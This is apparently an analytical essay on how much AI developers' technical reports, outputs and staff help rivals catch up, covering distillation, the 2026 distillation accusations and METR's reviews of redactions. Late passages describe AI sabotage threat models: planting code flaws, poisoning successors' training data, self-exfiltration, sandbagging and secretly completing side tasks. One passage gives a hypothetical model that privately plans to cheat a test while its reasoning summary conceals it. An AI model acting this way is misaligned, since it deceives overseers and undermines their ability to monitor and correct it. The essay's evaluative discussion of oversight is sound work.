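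The agents mostly failed after the coding stage. When the team marked only the code, o1 scored 43.4 per cent, but its code marks were a poor guide to its marks for the whole task (correlation 0.48). The agents' programs ran for an average of five and a half minutes, although the team allowed up to 12 hours to run each submission. More time to write them might not have helped. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) limited its agents to one hour because earlier PaperBench agents had improved little after that.

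These scores overstate what a reader could do with the paper alone. For every paper, the team added clarifications from the original authors on points the text left unclear or incomplete. A company that reads a competitor's report doesn't have this help unless it hires one of the competitor's staff.

The agents' scores are also out of date. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software. *AI R&D Automation* reports that the best score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can get a paper's original code to run and reproduce its results, rose from 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. The human result on PaperBench is less dated, and so is the contrast between the two tests. An agent with the code can now reproduce most results almost automatically, while rebuilding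 the same work from a written description requires filling in everything the description omits. A developer's code is therefore a much more valuable secret than a description of what the code does.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a recipe with gaps

The largest informal test of copying from a technical report began on January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek released the weights publicly and described the training in more detail than usual, but did not release the training data.

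DeepSeek had disclosed the main idea. It used group relative policy optimization, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. For example, if a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25 (the full method also rescales these numbers). DeepSeek scored the attempts with fixed rules, which works for mathematics because a program can check the final answer.

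*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed attempts to reproduce the model and reported that DeepSeek had not released the data or settings for either main training stage, reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples). DeepSeek's account also did not establish which version of the algorithm and which marking rules work best. Other teams had to experiment with the mix of problems, the size of the model, the length of text it could handle, the rewards, and how strongly to hold the model to its starting point.

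Zhang and colleagues conclude that, about 100 days after DeepSeek's release, reproductions had reached comparable performance with similar training procedures and open data. This is the best evidence that a report without data or settings can still help competitors a great deal. DeepSeek had shown that a fairly simple procedure worked, and from that alone, other teams knew where to direct their computing time.

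But it is hard to credit the report with all of this, because DeepSeek had also released R1 itself. Most of the teams that fine-tuned models on worked examples had R1 write the examples, so they were copying from its outputs as well as from a description.

### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a copier trains a weaker model, called the student, to imitate the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. The copier, who may be an individual with a laptop and a rented chip, sends the teacher a collection of questions and stores its answers. The copier then discards the wrong answers, using a program to check the mathematics or tests to check the code, and trains the student on the rest.

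Training changes the student's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which for one worked answer is

loss = −log (probability that the student would write this answer)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each token adds to the loss separately. A token the student would have written with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's steps in the teacher's order. If the copying goes well, the student will also take similar steps on questions the teacher never answered.

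A few years ago, it was unclear whether this gives the student real ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) studied open models trained to imitate commercial ones such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved the students' style and their ability to follow instructions, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. People hired to rate the answers had trouble seeing the difference, which helps explain why imitation had looked so promising. Gudibande and colleagues inferred that a company could protect its advantage by pretraining a powerful model. They added that if two groups had equally good pretrained models, one could cheaply mimic the behaviour of the other's product.

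The 2025 experiments had very different results. Many students started from Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models that Alibaba had released publicly, and learned from R1's long written reasoning. The results below are from Zhang and colleagues, and all the students have 32 billion parameters. AIME is a hard American school mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The last column gives a rough upper limit on the cost of buying the teacher's answers, assuming 20,000 tokens per example (few were longer) and a price of $10 per million tokens.

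| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Cost of answers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | $160,000 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 | 96.2 | $280,000 |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0 | – | $16,000 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | $160 |

Light-R1's student models matched DeepSeek's own distilled model with a tenth as many examples. The differences among the top three scores are not meaningful, since the 2024 competition had 30 questions and each is worth 3.3 points. LIMO used only 817 examples and scored about five questions lower. All of these student models, including DeepSeek's, are smaller than R1, and the table does not show that any of them matched it.

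The small datasets took more work to build than their size suggests. The s1K project sifted 59,000 questions from 16 sources to choose 1,000 examples. LIMO began with tens of millions of problems, removed the easy ones, and mixed answers from people with answers from several models, including R1. The teacher's answers may cost $160, but finding the 817 problems worth asking about takes much more effort. Once a team publishes such a list, everyone else can use it for free.

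Checking answers matters just as much. Bespoke-Stratos at first kept only 25 per cent of R1's reasoning examples, because a rule-based program rejected the rest. It kept 73 per cent when a small language model judged them instead. At those rates, collecting 16,700 good examples takes about 67,000 answers with the first method and 23,000 with the second. This is a small, public example of why developers keep their graders secret.

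The scores also need some discounting. If test questions leak into the training data, a student can score well from memory, and only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly reported removing such overlaps properly. Light-R1 reports that several of the open datasets contained some MATH-500 problems. On the 2025 competition, Light-R1's score fell to 64.3 per cent and LIMO's to 44.5. The questions may have been harder that year, but some leakage of the older ones could also explain the drop.

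Some of the change since 2023 comes from the starting models, because a few hundred examples can bring out an ability already acquired in pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues partly predicted this when they wrote about groups with equally good pretrained models. Another cause is what the teacher model reveals. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on the outputs of commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and compared training on full reasoning with training on questions and final answers alone. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

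| What the small model trained on | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

Seeing the reasoning made a very large difference on the arithmetic but added between one and five points on the harder problems. The small model seems to have learned mainly to write out its working before answering, which is nearly all that school arithmetic requires, and to have gained little of the mathematical knowledge that competition problems also demand. If so, a weaker form of the 2023 finding still holds, which is that distillation passes on a way of working more easily than knowledge, and the student model must already have much of the knowledge.

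The same researchers found that the student learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, but still learned a worthwhile amount. That matters because several developers now show customers only a summary.

Researchers have also recovered some facts about the architecture of commercial models by studying outputs obtained through ordinary paid access. Developers have responded by limiting what their services return, so this route is narrower than distillation, but a fact missing from a technical report isn't necessarily secret.

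### Which route helps which rival

A follower gains more from a leader's outputs than from descriptions of its methods. Distillation costs little and doesn't require understanding how the teacher model became good. On a narrow skill such as competition mathematics, it brought student models level with DeepSeek's own small model in about three months. But a student trained only to imitate has no obvious way to surpass its teacher. A company that has a model nearly as good as the leader's and wants to overtake it would learn little from the leader's answers but a good deal from its methods, which it could apply to its own larger model. Descriptions are therefore most valuable to the few competitors closest to the leader, who are also the most likely to have found the same methods already.

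Keeping methods secret doesn't stop distillation, as several developers say they have found. A developer that blocked all distillation could still reveal a method like SDPO in one sentence.

Most of the information in a modern system card would not have changed the results above if the copiers had also had one. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded, the number of attempts in a hacking test, the threshold for a biology rating and the model's habit of hiding obstacles would not have helped Sol look for a better training method or the Light-R1 team choose mathematics problems. PaperBench's agents needed settings and clarifications, which the system cards of 2026 leave out.

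Two kinds of passage could have helped a competitor. The first is any sentence that names a training idea, since GPT-6 Astra's best result came from an idea it partly recalled. The second is a description of how a grader works, if it is detailed enough to help a competitor as much as a better judge helped Bespoke-Stratos. Anthropic's section on reward hacking during training and OpenAI's page on alignment values training both come close to the subject of graders.

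Although 817 examples can produce a visible gain, the transcripts printed in cards probably contain too little text to help a copier much. If the 817 examples average 5,000 tokens, they total about 4 million. Anthropic's June 2026 card is 319 pages long, which at 600 tokens a page is fewer than 200,000 tokens, and most of those are prose and tables. The transcripts it does print usually show a model misbehaving, which developers would not want to teach a student model.

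### What a well-funded rival might do differently

All of these experiments were small. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, which could do Epoch's 3,000 GPU-hours of computing in under two minutes. A company of that size could have tried SDPO with hundreds of settings, and would probably not have given up after several bad results as Fable 5.1 did. It also employs people who have done similar work. Epoch's finding that agents struggled to use a method they knew is therefore weak evidence of what Google's or Anthropic's staff could do with the same description.

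Large companies can also save more from a disclosure. Suppose settling one design choice takes five trial runs, each costing 1 per cent as much as the final training run. Knowing the right choice in advance saves $500 if the final run costs $10,000, and $50 million if it costs $1 billion. University experiments cannot measure savings on that scale, which is the best argument for taking developers' worries about disclosing architecture and training settings seriously. But a big company has usually run many of these trials already, and in those cases the disclosure saves it nothing.

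Another limitation is that researchers can only test how well people copy published methods, and the most valuable methods may be unpublished. SDPO was simple enough to explain in a paper, but a frontier developer's recipe may consist of hundreds of choices that only work together, in which case a page about any one of them would help a competitor little. Mathematics and coding also dominate the distillation datasets because their answers are easy to check, so the results may not extend to the skills companies now care about most, such as research or running a long project.

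Improvements in AI agents could make a published description either more or less valuable to competitors. Clark reports that most people he meets at the leading companies now code entirely through AI systems. If agents also become good at running experiments, a competitor will be able to turn a published idea into a working method within days, and the idea itself will be the only thing worth hiding. But agents that can run experiments that well may soon come up with the ideas too, so a company could lose its lead even if no one read its technical report.

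## How fast rivals caught up and by what routes

Unlike the copying experiments, the industry's history involves real secrets and very large budgets. Several times since 2020, a company has released a model well ahead of its rivals' models, and the rivals have caught up, sometimes after reading an account of how the leader did it and sometimes without one. The companies chose for themselves whether to publish, so the cases differ in many ways besides disclosure.

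The table counts the months between public releases. In the first five rows, a rival counts as having caught up if its maker reported scores comparable to the leader's on standard benchmarks. The last row uses an independent index.

| Leader | What its maker disclosed | Model that caught up | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI), May 2020 | Architecture, size and data mix | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs), August 2021 | 14 |
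| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | Results, but not the method | Gemini Ultra (Google), February 2024 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | The same | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), July 2024 | 16 |
| o1 (OpenAI), September 2024 | Results and the general idea | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Method and weights, but not the data | QwQ-32B (Alibaba), March 2025 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), March 2026 | Results, and little about the method | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI), June 2026 | 3.4 |

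Different pairs of rows support opposite conclusions about whether disclosure shortens a developer's lead. OpenAI kept its lead for 14 months with GPT-3, which it described, and for 11 months with GPT-4, whose method it withheld. DeepSeek described R1 and kept its lead for six weeks.

Much of the difference in how fast rivals caught up comes from how much work they had left to do. In 2020 few companies were trying to build anything like GPT-3, and the published recipe was useless without a very large computer. By 2023 Google had the computers and a strong reason to hurry. Matching R1 required a good pretrained model, which Alibaba already had, and a comparatively short stage of reinforcement learning. Alibaba was also already working on the problem, having released a preview of QwQ in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek published R1's method.

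OpenAI disclosed more about o1 than its reputation for secrecy suggests. In its launch post, it explained that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering. The post included several complete examples of that reasoning and a graph of scores rising with more training and more thinking time. A company can hardly publicize a new kind of model without revealing the idea behind it, and a competent team could infer from these details what to try and that it would work. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day that DeepSeek released R1.

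The length of the lead also depends on the starting date. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, so its real lead over Google was closer to 18 months. The rivals' dates are just as approximate, since they also test models privately before release.

### How far behind the followers are now

Most of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now come from Chinese companies. The lag of open-weight models is therefore a fair proxy for China's lag, although some Chinese developers also keep models closed.

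The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to count the months between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open model to match it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this method to an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from hard benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post, applies it to score thresholds on 17 separate benchmarks, with about 110 data points. Epoch AI publishes an average lag for its Capabilities Index and, on its *Open-weight models* page, a separate estimate for hacking.

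| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capabilities Index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| The same post | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

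The longer lag measured on private benchmarks is probably more accurate. Developers can train on a public test's questions, either deliberately or because the questions were in data collected from the web, and developers who are behind have a stronger motive to do so, since they want to appear to have caught up. But the private tests may also happen to cover skills in which open models are weaker, so training on test questions may not explain the whole difference.

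The method also leaves out any lead that open models have not yet closed. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The method can't count the time open models take to reach 60 until one does. According to the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

The number of months by which a rival trails the leaders is an imperfect measure of commercial harm. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A rival that is further behind can therefore do more harm once its model is good enough to sell. The newsletter Interconnects is more reassuring for the leaders, arguing that the best closed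 models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up", though it expects them to stay close in coding.

These figures roughly limit how much of its lead a developer can lose through disclosure. If a rival is four months behind, learning a method can erase at most those four months, unless the rival uses the method to overtake. The gaps between the top American companies are even shorter, so they have less lead to lose, but overtaking is a real possibility.

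### Staff, leaks and guesswork

People carry methods from one company to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in March 2024 Anthropic reported that its Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. The founders left before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they could not have taken its recipe. They brought experience from building GPT-3, which no technical report fully conveys.

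Employers pay heavily for that experience. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of as much as $100 million. No company is known to have offered a similar sum for a competitor's unredacted system card. The figure doesn't measure the value of OpenAI's secrets, because Meta was also paying for future work and Altman had an interest in making his rival look desperate.

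The law does little to stop employees from carrying knowledge to rivals. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, xAI accused two former employees of stealing source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but did not claim that the recruiter had told them to do it. The amended complaint centred on a former senior engineer, Xuechen Li, as Konduparty (2026) reported for The American Bazaar. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that the complaint did not persuade Judge Lin that OpenAI had encouraged theft, and that xAI also sued a former engineer separately. Courts are more willing to act against someone who copies files, but an engineer who remembers which experiments failed can use that memory in the next job.

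Some of the information that OpenAI refused to publish about GPT-4 in 2023 has leaked. In July of that year, the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were the model's architecture, training compute and size, about 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI never confirmed the figures. If they were right, competitors knew much of GPT-4's design four months after its release, yet Google still needed seven more months to match it and Meta needed twelve. Meta did so with a different kind of architecture from the one SemiAnalysis described.

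Rivals can use a product's speed to estimate how many parameters its model uses at a time. To write one token for one user, a system has to read from memory all the parameters it uses for that token. Suppose a model runs on eight chips that together read 24 terabytes a second, and it writes 100 tokens a second. It can read at most 24,000 ÷ 100 = 240 gigabytes per token. If each parameter takes one byte, the model uses no more than about 240 billion parameters at a time. Competitors have to guess the number of chips, and the estimate fails if the company speeds up the model by having a smaller one draft the text. Prices give a second clue, since a company that isn't selling at a loss must be spending less than it charges. A developer that refuses to publish a parameter count therefore withholds the exact figure more than the general scale.

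### The distillation accusations of 2026

Rivals can distill a model without a leak or a new hire, and in 2026 American developers accused Chinese ones of doing so on an industrial scale. OpenAI had begun raising the issue privately soon after R1 came out. On February 12, 2026, it sent a memo to the House select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) said OpenAI had also detected new methods of evading its defences. Reuters also saw the memo, and The News International reported that OpenAI had traced some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees.

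Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Even 150,000 exchanges could improve a narrow skill. In the distillation experiments, about 79,000 well-chosen examples were enough for a small model to match DeepSeek's own on competition mathematics. The exchanges were also cheap. If MiniMax's averaged 5,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, the total would be about $1 million, far less than the cost of training a large model.

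The accused companies sought what developers omit from their technical reports. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, in effect using it as the grader for reinforcement learning. Anthropic said other distillers used models to generate tens of thousands of training tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The companies needed no published document for any of this except the announcement that a better model was available.

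Anthropic is an interested party because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and used the episode to argue for them. It described its evidence, including network addresses, account details that matched senior staff and reports from industry partners, but did not publish the records. It attributed the Chinese companies' progress "in significant part" to the exchanges but gave no measurement of how much they had improved any model. Anthropic conceded that distillation is a legitimate technique that leading developers use on their own models, and Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard practice begins.

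The U.S. government first responded in April. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, testified in the House that Google and xAI had made similar accusations and that R1 was the product of the first well-known distillation attack. DeepSeek had denied a version of that charge in September 2025, when Nature published its R1 paper. The company told the reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages it used for pretraining might have contained AI-generated text.

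On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such extraction and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate campaigns, as PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reported. The Next Web described the memo as a commitment to share intelligence with American companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The think tank IAPS went further in *AI Distillation Attacks*, calling for policy that addresses distillation and access to advanced chips together.

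In July, Kratsios named Moonshot, alleging that it had used large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Other critics called the accusation political and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

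Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, since no company could pretrain a model of that size in two weeks. It is weaker against the narrower claim that Moonshot used Fable's answers in the final stage of training, which takes much less time. The window may also have been longer than 15 days, because yaroslavvb's ranking already listed Fable 5 on June 17.

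In September the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and gave them significantly shorter development times and lower costs, but their summary gave no figures for either.

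One of the agencies' lists conflicts with the dates they gave. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the model underlying it. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before most of those American models existed. It updated both V3 and R1 later in 2025, which could explain why some of the newer models are listed. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies gave. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models, but the list isn't reliable proof of what went into R1.

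China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common practice of mutual learning, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. The foreign ministry called the agencies' advisory a smear (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

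How much distillation contributed is still disputed. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, cites a US official's view that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view fits the laboratory results better, since distillation worked best on student models that had already acquired much of the ability in pretraining.

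### What OpenAI lost and gained by hiding o1's reasoning

Worries about distillation had already limited what the public could see. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the original text. In its launch post, OpenAI listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning as factors in the decision, and acknowledged that it had disadvantages. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was soon emailing warnings to users who tried to extract the text, including a researcher who looked for security flaws in AI models.

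Developers have a sound competitive reason to hide a model's reasoning, because another model can learn much more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. But hiding the reasoning gave only partial protection. By November 2024, according to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used those to train an Alibaba model. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot had also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

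A distiller can use reconstructed reasoning as long as it is a sound route to the right answer, but someone looking for evidence of danger needs to see what the model actually wrote. Suppose a model asked to repair a program writes in its private reasoning that the test is easy to fool and that it will insert the expected output. If the summary reads "adjusting the function to pass the test", an outsider won't learn that the model planned to cheat. Members of the public see only summaries, so they can't repeat the monitorability tests in OpenAI's September 2026 card.

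OpenAI's monitoring argument does have some merit. If customers could read the raw reasoning, the company would feel pressure to train it to be polite and inoffensive, and the model might then learn to keep bad intentions out of the text, which would make the text weaker evidence. That is a reason to withhold the reasoning from the general public, but not from an outside evaluator who has promised confidentiality.

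Defences against distillation could also distort outside testers' results. Anthropic says it recognises distillers by very large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow ability, and a researcher running a safety benchmark may produce a similar pattern. The three agencies advised American companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. If a company mistook a tester for a distiller, the tester could publish results based on altered responses that ordinary customers don't receive.

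### Chips as the limit

A rival that has published methods and another model's outputs to train on still needs computing power. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, a White House official claimed in July that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, both the chips and distillation contributed to K3's success, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how much each contributed.

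A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing.

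That change can be put in terms of lead time. A follower is closest to the leader on the day it releases a model and then falls behind until the next one. If the leader improves steadily,

average lag = lag on release day + half the interval between releases

If a company is four months behind on release day and releases a model every six months, its lag rises from four months to ten and averages seven. If it releases one every 12 months, its lag rises to 16 months and averages ten. The loss of overseas chips would therefore add three months to the average, even if each new model still started only four months behind, which is unlikely with less computing power. That is nearly as much as the four months that an important training method was worth in the earlier illustration. But Moonshot's figure is a forecast from anonymous people a week after the rule took effect, and the company may find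 computing power elsewhere.

The Business Times also has the best direct evidence on the effects of blocking distillation. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the same pressures are delaying DeepSeek. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure on the industry from both Washington and American competitors. Because the safeguards and the chip rule came so close together, later releases won't show clearly which of them worked.

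While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 as a stopgap. Z.AI built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. Computation-saving methods like this are the kind that matter most to a company short of chips.

### Whether openness cost DeepSeek its lead

DeepSeek is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a frontier developer publishes in detail. It released a detailed report on V3 in December 2024 and one on R1 a month later, along with the weights of both models. Competitors used them. Moonshot built Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on an architecture very similar to V3's. By the summer of 2026, yaroslavvb and SemiAnalysis singled out Z.AI's and Moonshot's open models, and DeepSeek was no longer the obvious leader among Chinese developers.

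DeepSeek lost ground in China, and its openness probably helped the companies that passed it. But Moonshot and Z.AI also publish technical reports and weights, so DeepSeek did not fall behind companies that kept their methods secret. DeepSeek may also have been held back by a shortage of chips and by competition from the many Chinese companies that took up reasoning models after R1 made such models famous.

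The gap between open and closed models has widened since R1, and there are two possible explanations. American companies may have learned from DeepSeek's paper and applied its methods on much larger computers, in which case publication helped the richest companies most. Or they may have already known the methods, as OpenAI must have known most of them, and pulled ahead by spending more. Closed developers have published nothing that would settle the question, because they don't disclose which of their methods came from someone else.

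DeepSeek also gained worldwide fame from R1, which a count of months doesn't measure. The company had been little known, and the attention presumably helped it attract engineers and users. Releasing the weights alone would have brought much of that attention, since most people who tried R1 never read the report. The report itself persuaded specialists that the method worked, including the researchers at rival companies best able to use it.

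## What was cut from safety reports and what outside reviewers said of the cuts

Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit evaluation group, read several of its risk assessments in full and comment publicly on what the company removed before publication. A reader with both versions can judge whether the missing passages would have helped a competitor and whether they would have changed anyone's mind about the danger. Other readers have to guess, as they do with DeepSeek, because nobody outside that company knows what it held back.

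METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judges the redactions on four criteria. Scope is what kind of information Anthropic removed and how much. Justification is whether METR agrees with Anthropic's public reasons for the cuts. Balance is whether the cuts fairly weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. Materiality is whether anything removed bears on METR's disagreements with the report.

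The criteria can conflict on the same passage. A training recipe may be as commercially sensitive as the company claims, but the public interest in disclosing it may still be greater. The materiality test, read strictly, is also too narrow, because it covers only points on which METR disagrees with the company. A hidden passage that persuaded METR to agree would not count as material. METR didn't apply the test that strictly, and the passages it called material in its first review supported Anthropic's case.

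### Training details in the pilot report

In its October 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company examined nine ways this might happen, such as a model planting flaws in code to help its successors, poisoning their training data, or copying itself out of the company's control.

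Anthropic removed relatively little. It cut technical details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how model generations differ, and how far its internal research had progressed. It marked each cut where it occurred, and METR vouched for the marking, so readers could trust that nothing else had been cut. Anthropic said it made the cuts to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR accepted both reasons. METR thought the missing details would plausibly have benefited competitors, and that publishing them would have done little for safety or transparency and might even have done some harm.

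METR, which has no model of its own to sell, agreed with the developers' claim, at least for details of data and training. But its expertise is in testing models, and it did not estimate how much time a competitor would have saved. Its opinion that the passages mattered little to safety is therefore better evidence than its opinion that they were valuable to rivals.

METR found two exceptions, both about how much the models had changed. Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was close enough to Opus 4 for the same conclusion to hold. To check the first point, METR needed Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective compute. If effective compute had grown by half, Opus 4 would probably be similar to Sonnet 3.7, but a tenfold increase would mean that claim needed much more evidence. Competitors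 would also want this estimate, because they could use it to judge how fast Anthropic's methods and computing power together are improving.

METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared the effective-compute estimate and some details of the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1 with METR, but it did not publish them. METR considered that appropriate and acknowledged that its agreement about Opus 4.1 was based on redacted information. Readers of the published report therefore have to take METR's word for the last step in reaching that conclusion.

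Anthropic answered criticisms while METR was still reviewing drafts, and the number of issues METR listed fell from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant. Some of the remaining complaints concerned information that Anthropic had never written down. For example, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have found it very hard to sandbag (perform badly on purpose) because training had pushed it so strongly towards reliable work. METR objected that Anthropic had not described that training, which was its evidence for the claim, and that the training might have covered only short tasks and left the model able to sandbag on long ones.

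### Five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the March version, Anthropic made five redactions and explained each in a footnote, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one.

METR also checked the labels on the redacted passages. One of the four labeled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and METR would have described the fifth passage as a matter of operational security as well as public safety. Most readers will see only the labels, and California now requires developers to describe the character of what they redact. "Commercially sensitive" is a much looser category than intellectual property, since almost any unflattering fact about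 a product could qualify.

METR again agreed with Anthropic on the substance of the redactions. It thought that publishing the text would have harmed the company somewhat in all five cases without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Private correspondence had more. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some of the answers changed what METR thought of the published claims:

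- Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good conduct to be reassuring. After hearing privately how scale and training had changed, METR thought the differences were plausibly large enough to rule out strong reassurance of that kind.
- Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for reinforcement-learning exercises that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of them and that staff had checked those in another way. With this and other details, METR downgraded a significant objection to a minor one.
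- Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true ability was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the ability and slightly more worried about errors in the other experiments.

The first of these facts might have interested a competitor. The other two would have been useless to a competitor but would have helped a careful reader decide how much to trust the report. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out, because they were never in the report and so were not redactions.

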